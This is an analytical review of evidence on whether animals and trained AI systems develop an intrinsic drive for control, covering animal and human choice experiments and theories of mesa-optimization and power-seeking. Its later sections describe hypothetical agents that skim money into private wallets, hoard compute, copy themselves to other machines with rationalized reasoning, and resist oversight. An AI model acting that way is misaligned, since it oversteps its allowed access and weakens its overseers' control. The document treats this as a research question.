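| Curiosity | Interested | Interest depends on whether anything is left to learn | Interested until it is familiar |

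None of these predictions is easy to check. Learned value can fade very slowly. With a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.5, the click in the example would need 69 trials without food to lose half its value, and the lever would need more. An inborn liking for effects can also fade if, as White thought, the effects have to be new. Ideally, an experimenter would raise an animal so that nothing it did brought food or comfort, then give it something harmless to control. But it's hard to see how anyone could do this, because an animal that feeds itself learns at every meal that its movements bring food.

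### Babies and mobiles

Very young infants come closest to the ideal, since they have had the least time to learn. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, review experiments from the 1970s in which babies controlled something above their cribs. Carolyn Rovee-Collier ran a ribbon from a mobile to the baby's foot, so that kicking made the mobile move. Babies as young as three months varied their kicks and watched what happened. In other experiments, babies turned their heads on a pressure-sensitive pillow to move a mobile or switch on a pattern of lights. They kept doing this after they had stopped watching, except for a quick glance to check that it still worked. They smiled and cooed when their actions caused the effect, but not when it happened regardless of what they did.

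That last comparison counts against the idea that babies just like moving objects. Moving a mobile by kicking is also a kind of control that no human ancestor had. The continued head-turning is harder to explain by curiosity, because a baby that no longer looks is not learning much, although the glances suggest curiosity could still play some part. Curiosity more easily explains a 2023 study in which babies switched between kicking and lying still. Switching made the mobile move less, but it was a good way to find out whether they were causing the movement.

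Learned value is still a possible explanation at three months. By then, crying has brought a baby milk and comfort hundreds of times, so the baby may have learned that good things come from whatever responds to it. A specific instinct is also possible. Parents respond to a baby more than anything else around it does, and an instinct to enjoy people who answer back might also make the baby enjoy a responsive mobile.

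Yiu and colleagues tried to separate control from novelty in older children. They showed 80 children aged five to ten, and 120 adults, three imaginary machines that changed the size of a star placed in one of their slots. One machine produced the same size from every slot. Another produced random sizes. In the third, the size of the slot determined the size of the star, so it offered both variety and control, and only this machine had much empowerment. Asked to make an extra-small star, 46% of the children and 81% of the adults chose the right slot on this machine, compared with the one in three expected by chance.

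Participants then said which machine they would keep. For work that involved making new things, 49% of children and 75% of adults chose the machine with both variety and control, while 20% of children and about 7% of adults chose the random one. But control is useful for such work, so only the question about play tests whether people like control for its own sake. For play, 59% of adults still chose the machine with variety and control, while the children's choices were spread almost evenly over the three machines, with 31% choosing that one.

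If a general liking for control were inborn, we would expect children to show it at play, yet here only the adults showed it. This pattern fits learned value better. However, the evidence comes from only one question about pictures on a screen, and fewer than half of the children had found the right slot for the extra-small star, so many of them may not have understood how the machines differed.

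### Pigeons, rats and monkeys

Experiments with animals usually test whether they prefer having a choice when it brings no extra food. In a typical design, a pigeon pecks one of two lower keys, each of which opens a different set of upper keys. If it pecks one lower key more than the other, it presumably prefers the set that key opens. Catania (1975), in *Freedom and knowledge*, found that pigeons preferred a set with two working keys to a set with only one.

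Two lit keys differ from one in ways other than offering a choice, and later experiments removed some of these differences. In *Preference for Free Choice Over Forced Choice in Pigeons*, Catania and Sagvolden (1980) always lit four keys, and only pecks on green keys led to food. The free-choice set had three green keys and one red, while the forced-choice set had one green and three red. Both sets had the same number of keys and the same two colours, yet the pigeons consistently preferred the free-choice set. Two keys also offer more surface to peck than one, but when Cerutti and Catania (1997) compared the number of keys with their area in *Pigeons' preference for free choice*, the number mattered more.

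*Free-choice preference when one alternative is rarely or never chosen* (Catania, de Souza and Ono, 2005) tested whether pigeons like having an option they don't use. A peck on the green key brought food after 20 seconds, a peck on the yellow key brought it after 40 seconds, and the red key never brought any. The birds learned this with each key on its own. They could then open either a green and yellow set or a green and red set. In both they pecked almost only green, and one bird never pecked yellow or red. Even so, most of the five birds shifted slightly towards the set with yellow. Assuming an even baseline, a typical bird made about 52.5% of its pecks on the key that opened that set. Preference moved in the expected direction after 10 of the 12 times the researchers changed the sets.

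A preference for having an option that goes unused is close to the definition of a control drive. But this design doesn't rule out learned value, because yellow had led to food in training and red had not. The birds may have preferred the sight of a yellow key to a red one. Catania and colleagues think this unlikely, because if each extra key added some learned value, pigeons should like choice more as the number of options grows, and in earlier work they did not reliably do so. The researchers think this result also makes it harder to argue that pigeons learned to like choice because it had been rewarded. But the result is a problem for empowerment too. If the bird can tell the keys apart, two working keys give it 1 bit of empowerment and four give it 2 bits, so a pigeon that sought empowerment should prefer four.

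More recent work makes the preference for choice less certain. *The freedom to choose may be an artifact of a preference* (2026) describes a test of 11 pigeons in which every choice led to food half the time. Three birds preferred having a choice, seven were roughly indifferent and one preferred not having one. Two of the three that preferred a choice also strongly favoured a key in one position, so they may have wanted access to that key. A liking for variety could also explain some of the earlier results, since researchers at the University of Iowa (2026) found that pigeons kept varying their pecks even when food was guaranteed.

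In the most relevant rat study, *Rats' preference for earned in comparison with free food* (Carder and Berkowitz, 1970), rats preferred food they had earned to free food, as long as the work was not too hard. This may reflect a taste for having effects, but a lever that has often brought food also acquires value through learning. The experiment would have to continue for some time after the lever stopped delivering food to show whether the rats still had any liking for the lever.

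The monkey experiments are harder to explain away. In *Do monkeys choose to choose?*, Perdue, Evans and colleagues (2014) gave capuchin and rhesus monkeys a set of computer tasks. A monkey could select one icon to choose the order of the tasks itself, or another to have the computer choose it. According to the review *Choice, control, and animal welfare*, the monkeys preferred to choose, even when the computer used the same order they had chosen earlier. So they probably weren't just trying to get a better order, though this remains possible because a monkey may not want the same order every time.

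The same review describes a later experiment by Perdue and Brown with two icons that gave the same average reward but differed in risk. Each time a capuchin chose one icon, the other shrank, and it eventually disappeared if the monkey kept neglecting it. The monkeys periodically chose the icon they liked less, which restored it to full size. They were willing to make a less attractive choice to keep an option open, as an agent with a control drive would. Curiosity about the shrinking icon might produce the same behaviour at first, so it would help to know whether the monkeys still did this after seeing the icon shrink and grow hundreds of times. They may also have learned outside the experiment that food which disappears does not come back.

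### Paying to choose

In *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* (Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues, 2023), 58 adults played a game for money. On each trial, they could either choose between two abstract images or take a single image picked by the computer. The better of the two images paid exactly as often as the computer's image. Players opted to choose for themselves 64% of the time.

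Munuera and colleagues checked whether curiosity explained the preference for the free option. The players had already learned how often each image paid, so there was little left to find out. In one version, one of the free images always paid and the other never did. Players still took the free option 66% of the time and almost always picked the image that paid, and their interest did not decline over the trials. They earned slightly less this way because they occasionally picked the wrong image.

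In a second experiment, with 36 people, the researchers varied how often the computer's image paid, while the best free image paid 75% of the time throughout. Players took the free option on 68% of trials when the computer's image also paid 75% of the time, on 49% when it paid 85%, and on 39% when it paid 95%. The researchers estimate that the average player would have been indifferent between the two options if the computer's image paid 88% of the time, so the chance to choose was worth about as much as a 17% increase in the probability of being paid.

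These are some of the clearest signs that people value choice for more than what it brings them, but they don't show that this preference is inborn. Adults have spent decades in a world where choosing for themselves usually gets them better results. A preference learned over that time would appear at once in a new game and would not fade in a single session.

The third experiment also casts doubt on whether players wanted control or only the act of choosing. The same 36 people played a version in which the computer sometimes swapped the image they had picked for the other one. All the images paid equally often. Without swaps, choosing between two images gives a player 1 bit of empowerment over which image appears. This falls to 0.39 bits if the computer swaps them 15% of the time, and to 0.12 bits at 30%. Yet players took the free option on 69% of trials without swaps, and this rate fell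 by only 2.4 percentage points at the lower swap rate and 5.4 at the higher one. The decline was too small to distinguish from chance. Swaps did make players less likely to return to the free option after a trial without a choice. But players who had just chosen freely kept doing so at the same rate, even though they had lost most of their influence. People who tracked their empowerment closely would have reacted more strongly. A learned habit of choosing, or a simpler inborn liking for making selections, fits this result better.

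### Making humans out of clay

Little Alchemy 2 is an online game very unlike the conditions in which humans evolved. Players start with earth, fire, water and air, and combine two elements at a time to try to make a new one. There are 720 elements to find. Players are not paid and have no deadline. Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, analysed the moves of 29,493 players, who tried about 4.7 million combinations.

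The researchers measured an element's empowerment by counting the new elements it could help make. Clay combined with life makes a human, which leads to 83 other elements, while space combined with life makes an alien, which leads only to a UFO. Players can't see these numbers, so the researchers trained neural networks to estimate what a combination would probably produce from the meanings of the words. They then compared each combination a player tried with a random one the player could have tried instead.

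Estimated empowerment predicted the players' choices with a coefficient of 0.38, compared with 0.22 for a preference for elements they had seldom used, a simple form of curiosity. Part of the empowerment effect arose because only a successful combination produces an element that players can use again. When Brändle and colleagues compared successful combinations only with other successful ones, and failures with failures, the coefficient for empowerment fell to 0.08, still clearly above zero. Players were also more likely to continue the game after making elements with many uses, whereas success by itself made them slightly more likely to stop.

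The researchers then built two smaller versions with the same underlying rules. One kept the familiar names and pictures, while the other had nonsense names and scrambled pictures. Empowerment had a coefficient of 0.30 among the 97 people who played the familiar version and −0.05 among the 98 who played the scrambled version, so the preference for empowering combinations had disappeared.

This shows that a general drive for control, if there is one, depends heavily on what people have learned about the world. A player who knows that humans make tools and cities can guess that "human" will be a useful element. The result is still consistent with a general drive, since someone who wants more options can't pursue them without knowing which elements provide them.

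The larger difficulty is that a player who cares only about finding new elements also has a reason to make a human first. Comparing equally successful combinations controls for the immediate benefit of a discovery, but not for the later discoveries it makes possible. Players may therefore have wanted options to satisfy their curiosity or complete a collection. In the two smaller versions, the researchers paid players for each new element, which gave them a financial reason to want options too. Brändle and colleagues acknowledge that other strategies, such as aiming for a particular element, might also explain the data.

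A small change to the game could help separate these explanations. Suppose players know they have one move left and can make either a human or an alien, neither of which they have made before. A player who wants new elements gains one either way, and a player who wants a human only for what it leads to would have no moves left to use it. A player with a drive for options would still tend to make the human.

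## How training by gradient descent differs from natural selection

Even if evolution gave animals a general liking for control, training won't necessarily give one to an AI system. Whether it does depends partly on which stage of AI development corresponds to natural selection. Some researchers compare training to evolution, so that the trained network is like an animal that may have inborn drives. Others compare training to the learning an animal does during its life, and compare the designers' work to evolution.

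### Training as evolution

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) set out the first comparison in detail in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimizer as a system that searches among possibilities for those that score well by some standard it represents internally. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches for parameters that do well in training. The network it produces may or may not be one. A bottle cap is designed to keep water in a bottle but doesn't search for anything, and image classifiers are generally like the cap. If a network compares plans and picks the best by its own standard, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer and its standard the mesa-objective.

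Developers choose the score used in training, but they do not directly choose the mesa-objective. Training can preserve any mesa-objective that produces good scores. Similarly, evolution selected for fitness and produced people who plan how to get food and company, and who sometimes decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues offer this only as an "evocative analogy" and do not expect it to hold up under intense scrutiny.

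By this comparison, a control drive could form inside a network much as it may have formed in animals. The training score would play the role of fitness in Singh and colleagues' model, and the mesa-objective would play the role of the reward function. Like a cached drive, the mesa-objective would spare the network from having to work out which proxies lead to a high score, a benefit Hubinger and colleagues call pre-computation.

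Buckman points out in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that, given a few assumptions, the expected change in a trait under natural selection follows the gradient of fitness, the direction in which fitness rises fastest. Selection then takes the same steps as gradient descent, but far less efficiently. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro, in *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, likewise describe the training of language models as a very fast kind of evolution. But selection changes genes, which build a brain that goes on learning for years, whereas gradient descent directly changes the network that acts.

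### Training as a lifetime of learning

Steven Byrnes (2021) built the second comparison on this difference in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He compares the code of a program that learns to play Pac-Man to the human genome, its training run to learning within a lifetime, and the trained program to an adult. Nothing in this comparison corresponds to evolution, because engineers wrote the code.

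Byrnes expects engineers to keep this role. He argues that automated search is a good way to produce programs that need little compute to run but are too complicated to write by hand, such as image classifiers. A learning algorithm, by contrast, can occupy a supercomputer for weeks in a single run, but it rests on a few general principles that people can work out for themselves. Developers may search automatically for the best number of layers or learning rate, but Byrnes does not count this as evolution, since people still design the algorithm that the search adjusts.

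Quintin Pope, another critic of the evolutionary comparison, compares how often brains and evolution make updates. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) assumes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which gives about 1.2 billion brain updates for each step that evolution takes. Death erases nearly all of those updates, apart from what culture passes on. AI developers put most of their computing power into one large training run, and no sensible developer would train a network for billions of steps and then delete it to make one small change to the training code.

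Pope concludes that the gap between human values and fitness came from this two-level arrangement, so it gives no reason to expect a similar gap in AI. The claim about AI goes too far if it means that a single level of training can't produce such a gap. The network that learned to head for the top right corner of its mazes, rather than for the cheese, had only one level of training. Pope's argument weakens the inference from human evolution, but we need evidence from trained networks to tell how large the gap will be in AI.

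If training is like a lifetime of learning, it produces learned values and habits, such as the value a lever acquires when pressing it delivers food pellets. A network would then come to seek control in situations like those where control had led to reward. It would have something like an inborn drive only if developers wrote one into the reward function, as Ji and colleagues did for their agents in Crafter, or if they searched over reward functions and the search selected one. Metoyer's search came close to this when it found a reward for new effects.

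*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) uses both levels. It accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company trains an AI researcher called Agent-3. In the part of its comparison that follows, a "chain of thought" is the text a model writes while working through a problem.

| | Person | Corporation | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower, indirect change | Natural selection | The market | The company tries different models, architectures and training methods |
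| Direct change | Learning during life | Responding to incentives over several years | Gradient descent, guided by a reward function |
| Long-term thinking | Deliberate reasoning | Meetings and messages | Chain of thought |
| Short-term thinking | Quick intuition | Quick decisions by individuals | One pass through the network |

The first row allows for some selection even on Byrnes's view. If a company keeps its most successful models and drops the others, a drive for control that happened to accompany success could spread without anyone choosing it. However, a company tries few models compared with the number of animals in a species over generations, so this selection would probably be too weak to create such a drive, though it could preserve one that training had produced. In Kokotajlo's scenario, developers mostly train old models further instead of starting from scratch, so each model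 would inherit what the last one learned.

The difference between inborn drives and learned values also matters less once a network is in use. A rat that has learned to value a lever for its pellets keeps learning, so the lever loses its value some time after the pellets stop. A network's parameters usually stay fixed after training, so a network that has learned to seek control may keep doing so however often control turns out to be useless, unless it adapts to what it reads during a task or its developers train it again. Its reward function also usually stops operating when training ends, whereas a rat carries its reward function in its brain for life. A learned liking for control could therefore last in a finished network as if it were inborn. The second comparison is the better guide to how such a liking would arise, but it doesn't imply that the liking would fade.

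### Predicting text and earning rewards

Developers usually train a language model in at least two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a huge amount of text. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters to make the token that came next more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks or answers questions, and a score for the result guides the adjustments.

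Pretraining scores a network on how well it predicts existing text, not on the consequences of actions. If a history book contains the sentence "The general refused to give up his command," the network gets the same credit for predicting "command" whether keeping it led the general to win or lose the war. Because the text is already written, the network's predictions cannot change what comes next. Influence over the world therefore cannot improve its score, so a liking for control would not help at this stage.

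A network might still acquire something like a liking for control from people. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) describes pretraining as turning observations directly into behaviour. A person who sees someone join a queue learns that queuing is possible, but joins only if they want something from it. A pretrained network that has seen a piece of text tends to produce similar text in a similar context, with no wanting involved. Byrnes thinks the network also acquires human-like desires, habits and beliefs, because these underlie the behaviour it reproduces. If people like control, whether that liking is innate or learned, a network trained on their text could pick up some of it.

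*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, casts more doubt on the idea that predicting a trait requires having it. It notes that a system can predict what drunk people will say without becoming drunk. The two positions can be reconciled. A network fresh from pretraining can continue a tyrant's speech or a hermit's diary, so it has probably learned many patterns of wanting and not wanting control, none of them dominant. Later training can then make one pattern the usual one.

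Reinforcement learning does score consequences. In one form, people or other AI systems rate the model's answers. In another, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a program checks whether the model succeeded, for example by running the code it wrote. Byrnes describes this second form as selecting for success by any means necessary. If reading an extra file helps a model's code pass its tests, training will strengthen whatever led the model to open the file.

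Byrnes nevertheless thought in 2025 that language models got most of their abilities from pretraining. In an example with guessed numbers, a network's chance of producing a difficult proof starts at 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining raises it to 0.1%, reinforcement learning from ratings to 1%, and reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards to 30%. If each doubling of the probability counts as one bit, pretraining supplies about 156 bits, and the two later stages supply about 3 and 5. He added that this balance could change as developers did more reinforcement learning.

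Reinforcement learning could have a large effect on a network's motives even if it supplies only a small share of the bits of information in training. Choosing one of 32 characters that the network can already imitate takes only 5 bits. If one of those characters tends to seek control and does better on the training tasks, reinforcement learning could select that character rather than build the tendency from nothing.

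### How much feedback, and how much room

According to the supplement, natural selection could gain only a handful of bits of information about our ancestors per generation. All of that information had to fit in a genome of about 3 billion DNA bases, or 750 megabytes. By contrast, for every batch of text, gradient descent calculates how a small change to each parameter would have affected the model's predictions. The largest version of Llama 3.1, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, more than a thousand times as much as the genome.

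The small size of a genome favours general solutions. In the supplement's example, our ancestors did better if they looked like good friends, and genes that make someone a real friend are a simple way to achieve that. A complete guide to when it is safe to betray people would not fit in a few genes. By the same reasoning, a genome can't list everything worth controlling, and a general liking for control would save space. A large network has room for thousands of separate habits, such as copying a file before editing it, each tied to the situations where it helps, so it has less need of a general liking for control.

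Gradient descent has less need for simple solutions than natural selection does, but Hubinger and colleagues still expect training to favour them, partly because developers often penalize large parameters and partly because neural networks tend to fit simple functions even without a penalty. Gradient descent can also build on concepts the network has already learned, whereas genes have to shape a brain before it has learned what money or a password is. By the time reinforcement learning begins, a language model has been trained on text about money, passwords, permissions and political office, and probably represents what they have in common. A modest adjustment might then make it more inclined to seek all of them, an inclination that would be hard to encode in a genome.

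But the same knowledge makes a stand-in less necessary. Hubinger and colleagues point out that early humans could not learn about DNA from anything they saw or heard, so to care about fitness they would have needed an inborn model of it. A language model's instructions usually specify the task, so the model can aim at the task itself, which is much closer than control to what earns the score.

Reinforcement learning also provides much less feedback than pretraining. A task that the model can only pass or fail yields at most one bit per attempt, and an attempt may involve thousands of tokens. If the model passes 1% of the time, the average is about 0.08 bits per attempt. Natural selection also provides little feedback, but Abrantes and colleagues note that evolutionary algorithms discard most of what happened during an agent's life, while reinforcement learning uses the record of situations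 and actions to decide what to adjust. A network still has the least direct guidance on long tasks with a single score at the end, so an intermediate aim such as control could help it most on those tasks.

### What lasts after an attempt

An animal that wins a territory today will usually still have it tomorrow. In training, each attempt typically begins in a fresh copy of the environment. If a network obtains an administrator's password in one attempt, it loses the password when the attempt ends and keeps only the changes to its parameters. Gaining control is therefore worth the effort only if it increases the network's reward within the same attempt.

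Suppose that gaining access to a system takes five steps and saves one step on each later part of a task. Gaining access would add two steps to a task with three later parts, but save fifteen on a task with twenty. Kokotajlo imagines that Agent-3 trains almost entirely on short tasks, such as mathematical puzzles and coding challenges, and that week-long tasks make up only a tiny portion of its training. Such training would rarely reward forms of control that take many steps to gain, though a short task can still reward one that takes few. Agent-3 manages week-long work largely by generalizing from short tasks, so a scarcity of long tasks in training does not guarantee that it will avoid seeking control when given one.

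Control could be useful over a longer period if something carried over from one attempt to the next. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues discussed networks that keep information between attempts, which they called completely hypothetical, and thought that this would allow more long-term learning. In Kokotajlo's scenario, millions of copies of Agent-3 share memories through a database. Memory alone would do little to strengthen a liking for control, because each score would mainly reinforce what the network did during that attempt. If developers instead scored the system on what it achieved over many attempts, the accounts, tools and allies it gained early could raise its score much later, much as a territory can help an animal reproduce long after the animal gains it.

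### Different tasks with a shared means

A network can hardly have final goals that guide its plans if it does not plan. Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to argue that varied tasks encourage planning. Suppose the network will face N situations, each needing a completely different policy. Training has P bits of effort to spend, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. It can spend them on tuning the network's responses in advance, which spreads them over all N situations, or on building a network that can contribute x bits of search by itself in whatever situation it meets. If building that ability costs f(x) bits, the best choice is

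$$x^* = \arg\max_x\; \frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

For example, let P be 10,000 and let f(x) be x². With 10 situations, the best x is 5, so in each situation the network's own search supplies 5 bits and advance tuning supplies 997.5. With 100 situations, the search supplies 50 bits and tuning supplies 75. With 200, the search supplies 100 bits and tuning supplies none. The choice of x² is arbitrary, and Hubinger and colleagues say their model makes many questionable assumptions. Still, the model shows why a plant in one spot can manage with fixed responses while an animal that travels may benefit from planning.

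Varied tasks alone would not give a planner a drive for control, since it could plan for whatever goal each task sets. Control also has to be useful across the tasks. Mathematical problems vary a great deal, but the solver usually has nothing to take control of. Repairing a server, organizing a conference and searching a company's records differ more in content, but more access and information tend to help with all three.

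Hubinger and colleagues say that pre-computation requires a relatively stable relation between the proxy and the score. An imperfect relation may be enough if using the proxy leaves the network more computation for making good plans. They expect this saving in computation to grow as environments become more complex, but a complex environment also offers more proxies. To emerge from training, a liking for control would have to do better than other proxies, such as a liking for finished checklists or satisfied graders.

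### How much the network can think

The main reason to expect an inborn stand-in for fitness in animals was that they could not work out how each act would affect their number of descendants. How far this applies to a language model depends on how much it can reason before acting. According to an estimate in the supplement, the largest Llama 3.1 model carries out about 500 sequential steps for each token, about four in each of its 126 layers. Longer chains of reasoning have to pass through the tokens it writes, so a model that must answer immediately has more use for stored conclusions than one that can write pages first.

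A model that can write out its reasoning before acting often needs only a little text to reason about control. For example, "I should get access to the logs, because I may need them later" might take 20 tokens. Repeating such reasoning at 50 points in a 10,000-token task would use 10% of the tokens, while writing the plan once and referring back to it would use 0.2%. Either amount is tiny compared with planning across 100 billion neural cycles.

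Even a large computational burden has no effect on training unless it lowers the score. A developer might make it do so by penalizing long answers, limiting the number of tokens or ending the task after an hour. Hubinger and colleagues say that a time penalty makes training less likely to produce a network that searches for plans, but that if such a network does appear, the penalty favours one that pursues ready-made proxies over one that derives everything from the real objective. Kokotajlo likewise expects networks to gradually stop reasoning from the task to the means useful for it, because that reasoning uses computation.

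### When storing the liking would pay

A little algebra puts these considerations together. Suppose that in a share q of training situations, control raises the score by b, and that in the rest, seeking it lowers the score by h. One network always seeks control. Another works out whether control will help, which costs it c points of score in each situation. It never seeks control where control would hurt, but it overlooks a share e of the cases where control would help. The average effects on their scores are

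$$\text{always seeks: } qb-(1-q)h \qquad\quad \text{works it out: } (1-e)qb-c$$

so the network that always seeks control does better when

$$c + eqb > (1-q)h$$

The left side is the loss from reasoning, in effort and missed chances. The right side is the loss from a blanket liking for control in situations where it misfires. Let b be 10, h be 5, c be 0.2 and e be 5%. If q, the share of situations in which control helps, is 90%, the left side is 0.65 and the right side is 0.5, so the liking is the better policy. If q is 80%, the left side is 0.6 and the right side is 1, so reasoning is better. A better reasoner gains less from the liking. If e is 1% and q is 90%, the left side falls to 0.29 while the right side is 0.5, so reasoning is again better. This is Sorg's result about bounded agents in another form.

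A third network could outperform both by learning separate habits, such as seeking access when repairing servers but not when answering exam questions. It would avoid the computation that reasoning requires and most of the misfires. A general liking for control has the advantage only when the situations are too numerous or unfamiliar for such habits and the network can't easily distinguish the ones where control does harm.

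Pretraining does not meet these conditions because control brings no benefit there (b is zero). Reinforcement learning on short, self-contained problems mostly does not meet them either, for the same reason. The conditions are most likely to hold in reinforcement learning on long and varied tasks, where access and information usually help, the score comes at the end, and extra reasoning lowers the score.

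Developers can change the balance by having graders deduct points when a model takes access it does not need, which raises h. Increasing h from 5 to 50 in the first example raises the right side from 0.5 to 5, far more than the liking saves. But h includes only the penalties that graders actually impose. If they notice one case in twenty, a penalty of 50 averages 2.5, and with no other harm to the score, the right side is only 0.25, so the liking would again be a net benefit.

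## The case that training would make control an end in itself

Alex Turner's power-seeking theorems were about how agents would behave under most of the goals they could have. In 2024 he argued, based on which behaviour training strengthens, that AI agents may come to want power for its own sake as well as seeking it as a means. His examples of power are mostly money and computing resources, so this is much the same as a drive for control.

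### Six premises

Turner argues as follows:

1. People will set up AI systems to complete tasks reliably on their own.
2. This will strengthen whatever behaviour gets tasks done reliably, and the behaviour will carry over to new situations.
3. Many tasks involve seeking power.
4. The AI will complete those tasks by seeking power.
5. Training will therefore reward it again and again for actions that gained power.
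6. The circuits that training strengthens in this way will probably favour power for the AI itself, not just for the user's benefit.

He concludes that the AI will probably seek power for itself when it can. In another version of the argument, he claims only that there is a decent chance it will.

Turner gives two invented examples. In the weak one, an agent reserves more computing capacity than its experiments need, in case something comes up. It bargains so hard for revenue that it spoils useful relationships. When it earns money online for its user, it also moves a little into its own Bitcoin wallet. Turner regards this behavior as wasteful rather than dangerous, and closer to a statistical bias than a plan. Except for the wallet transfers, any one of these decisions could pass for an honest mistake.

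In the strong illustration, the agent copies itself to other machines in case something happens to the original. In its chain of thought, the agent might reason that it could lose its current machines at short notice, so a smaller copy running elsewhere would serve the user best. In a person, we would call this motivated reasoning. Turner's agent needs no secret long-term plan and might even care about people, but it keeps acquiring a bit more, each time giving a reason that sounds responsible.

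Turner compares this to sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with their users. Developers train a chatbot to give answers that people approve of, and people tend to approve of agreement. He hypothesizes that training therefore strengthens circuits that echo the user's beliefs as well as circuits that answer the question.

Sycophancy makes the general mechanism more believable, but it is tied more directly to the score than power is. When people rate answers, their approval is the score, so flattery raises it immediately, whereas power helps only if the agent uses it for the task. An agent that gathers servers for an experiment but fails to run it earns nothing for the servers, so training has more opportunity to separate the useful behaviour from the excess.

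Turner predicts, with varying confidence, that agents will be easier to steer towards seeking power than towards other goals. He also predicts that they will seek power in situations unlike their training, but in ways that do not seem to belong to a larger plan for power. Both predictions apply to systems built within three years, or up to 2027. He admits that they are imprecise, but says he would count their failure as at least some evidence against his view.

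### From a rewarded action to a lasting motive

The first two premises mostly describe what developers of AI agents are trying to do. Whether many tasks involve seeking power depends on how broadly power is defined. If renting a server or opening a log file counts, most long computer tasks involve some power-seeking. Far fewer involve gaining power over people. An AI that wanted server access for its own sake would have a kind of control drive, but that would not amount to a wish to dominate anyone. Deci and Ryan make a similar distinction between an inborn need for competence and a learned desire for dominance.

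Repeated reward also doesn't always make a behavior more likely. Suppose an agent asks for administrator access in half of its attempts at a task, and succeeds in 60% of those attempts and 50% of the others. A common training method compares each attempt with the average, here 55%, so it makes the request more likely. If the agent succeeded 55% of the time either way, the adjustments would cancel out on average, however many successful attempts included the request. If it asked for access every time, there would be no attempts without the request for comparison, and training would leave the tendency roughly unchanged. Turner's argument therefore holds only if power-seeking works better than the alternatives the agent actually tries.

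The effect can also reverse during training. Alparslan (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested successive versions of the language model OLMo-3 during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The rate of behaviour such as resource acquisition and resistance to oversight rose from 25.0% to 46.1% early on, then fell to 11.8% by the end. This result comes from one benchmark and one family of models, but it suggests that more reinforcement does not always increase power-seeking.

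Turner's last premise is the hardest to establish. Training adjusts the parameters that produced a rewarded action, but different processes can produce the same action. An agent might ask for access because it has worked out that this task requires it, because it has learned that repair jobs usually go better with access, or because it likes having access. When access helps, the agent earns the same score whichever reason it had.

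Turner makes a similar point about supervision. Developers can grade an agent's results, such as whether its code passes tests, or the way it worked. Either way, an agent that gains power temporarily for the user's task may take the same steps as one that wants it for itself, so rewarding those steps might strengthen either motive. He hopes for methods that base feedback on activity inside the network instead.

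But this difficulty also affects his argument. If both motives earn the same score, the score alone can't favour the wrong one. Some other factor has to, such as the computation that a built-in liking for control saves.

The premise also combines two changes. Control becomes an end instead of a means, and it comes to serve the AI instead of the user. Training on tasks could plausibly cause the first change without the second. When an agent rents a server during training, the server raises its score only by helping with the task. Money in a private wallet would not raise the score. Reserving too much computing capacity is therefore a natural extension of what training rewards, but skimming money is not, unless the agent picked up the idea elsewhere, perhaps from human text. The self-copying agent is an intermediate case, because if agents in training sometimes lost their machines halfway through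 a task, those that kept a backup would have scored better.

### What many tasks have in common

An agent could also pick up countless other likings in training, so we need a reason to expect this one. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) offers the rule of thumb that, other things being equal, a network is more likely to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward. For example, a liking for short error logs would help an agent only when it repairs servers, while a liking for access could help with many kinds of task. If developers add ten more kinds of task, the liking for short logs will affect the average score even less, but the liking for access may affect it as much as before.

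Ngo and colleagues expect varied training to remove many, but not all, accidental correlations between goals and rewards. Many real tasks require resources, so training could consistently reinforce the goal of acquiring them. They compare this to humans evolving a desire for social approval, which correlated with genetic fitness. The correlation need not be perfect, because a network could learn the goal along with narrow exceptions for the few cases where it doesn't help. They add that goals that earn reward on many training tasks will probably be useful after training for roughly the same reasons. If so, acquiring resources out of a learned liking for them would usually look sensible.

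However, Ngo and colleagues define a goal broadly. By their definition, a network has a goal if it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to certain outcomes. This does not explicitly separate final goals from instrumental ones. They note that a strict reading of "consistently" would require the network to pursue the goal even when it is useless, so only a final goal would qualify. Many tasks need resources, which could explain why a network would become good at getting them, but it doesn't follow that the network will pursue them when they have no use. One agent they describe did do this. It had learned to open boxes with keys where keys were scarce, and it kept collecting keys when it already had more than it could use.

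The rule of thumb also favours a strong competing goal, which is following instructions. In nearly every training task, the agent earns its reward by doing what the instructions ask, so following them should correlate with reward at least as consistently as having resources does. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that a network may learn several goals, some of them good. Control's breadth gives it an advantage over narrow likings, such as the one for short logs, but no obvious advantage over following instructions.

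### How a means might lose its purpose

Kokotajlo's *AI Goals Forecast* describes how a drive for control could grow even in an agent that starts out trying to help. After pretraining, developers train the model to follow instructions, and it usually settles into the role of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. They then train it to do long tasks by itself, and it learns that a good assistant needs to gather information, accumulate resources and impress people. At first, it does these things because it has reasoned that they will help. In Kokotajlo's account, this reasoning uses computation, and training gradually reduces it until it almost never happens. The agent still gathers resources, but no longer because it has worked out that they will help anyone.

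He gives three examples of means that might become final goals in this way. Learning important things is often useful, so an AI might develop curiosity. Resources are often useful, so it might develop a drive to accumulate them. Highly repetitive situations are often traps, so it might develop something like boredom. Only the drive for resources is clearly a drive for control, although curiosity and boredom could also lead an agent to places where it has more influence.

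Kokotajlo also describes a milder outcome, in which an agent has a strong bias towards keeping its options open and regards this as a rule of thumb that serves its official goals. The agent follows the bias unless it obviously conflicts with those goals. Such an agent would give up a spare server if its instructions plainly required it, but would keep the server if nobody brought it up. A developer who tested the agent only with explicit instructions would not notice the bias.

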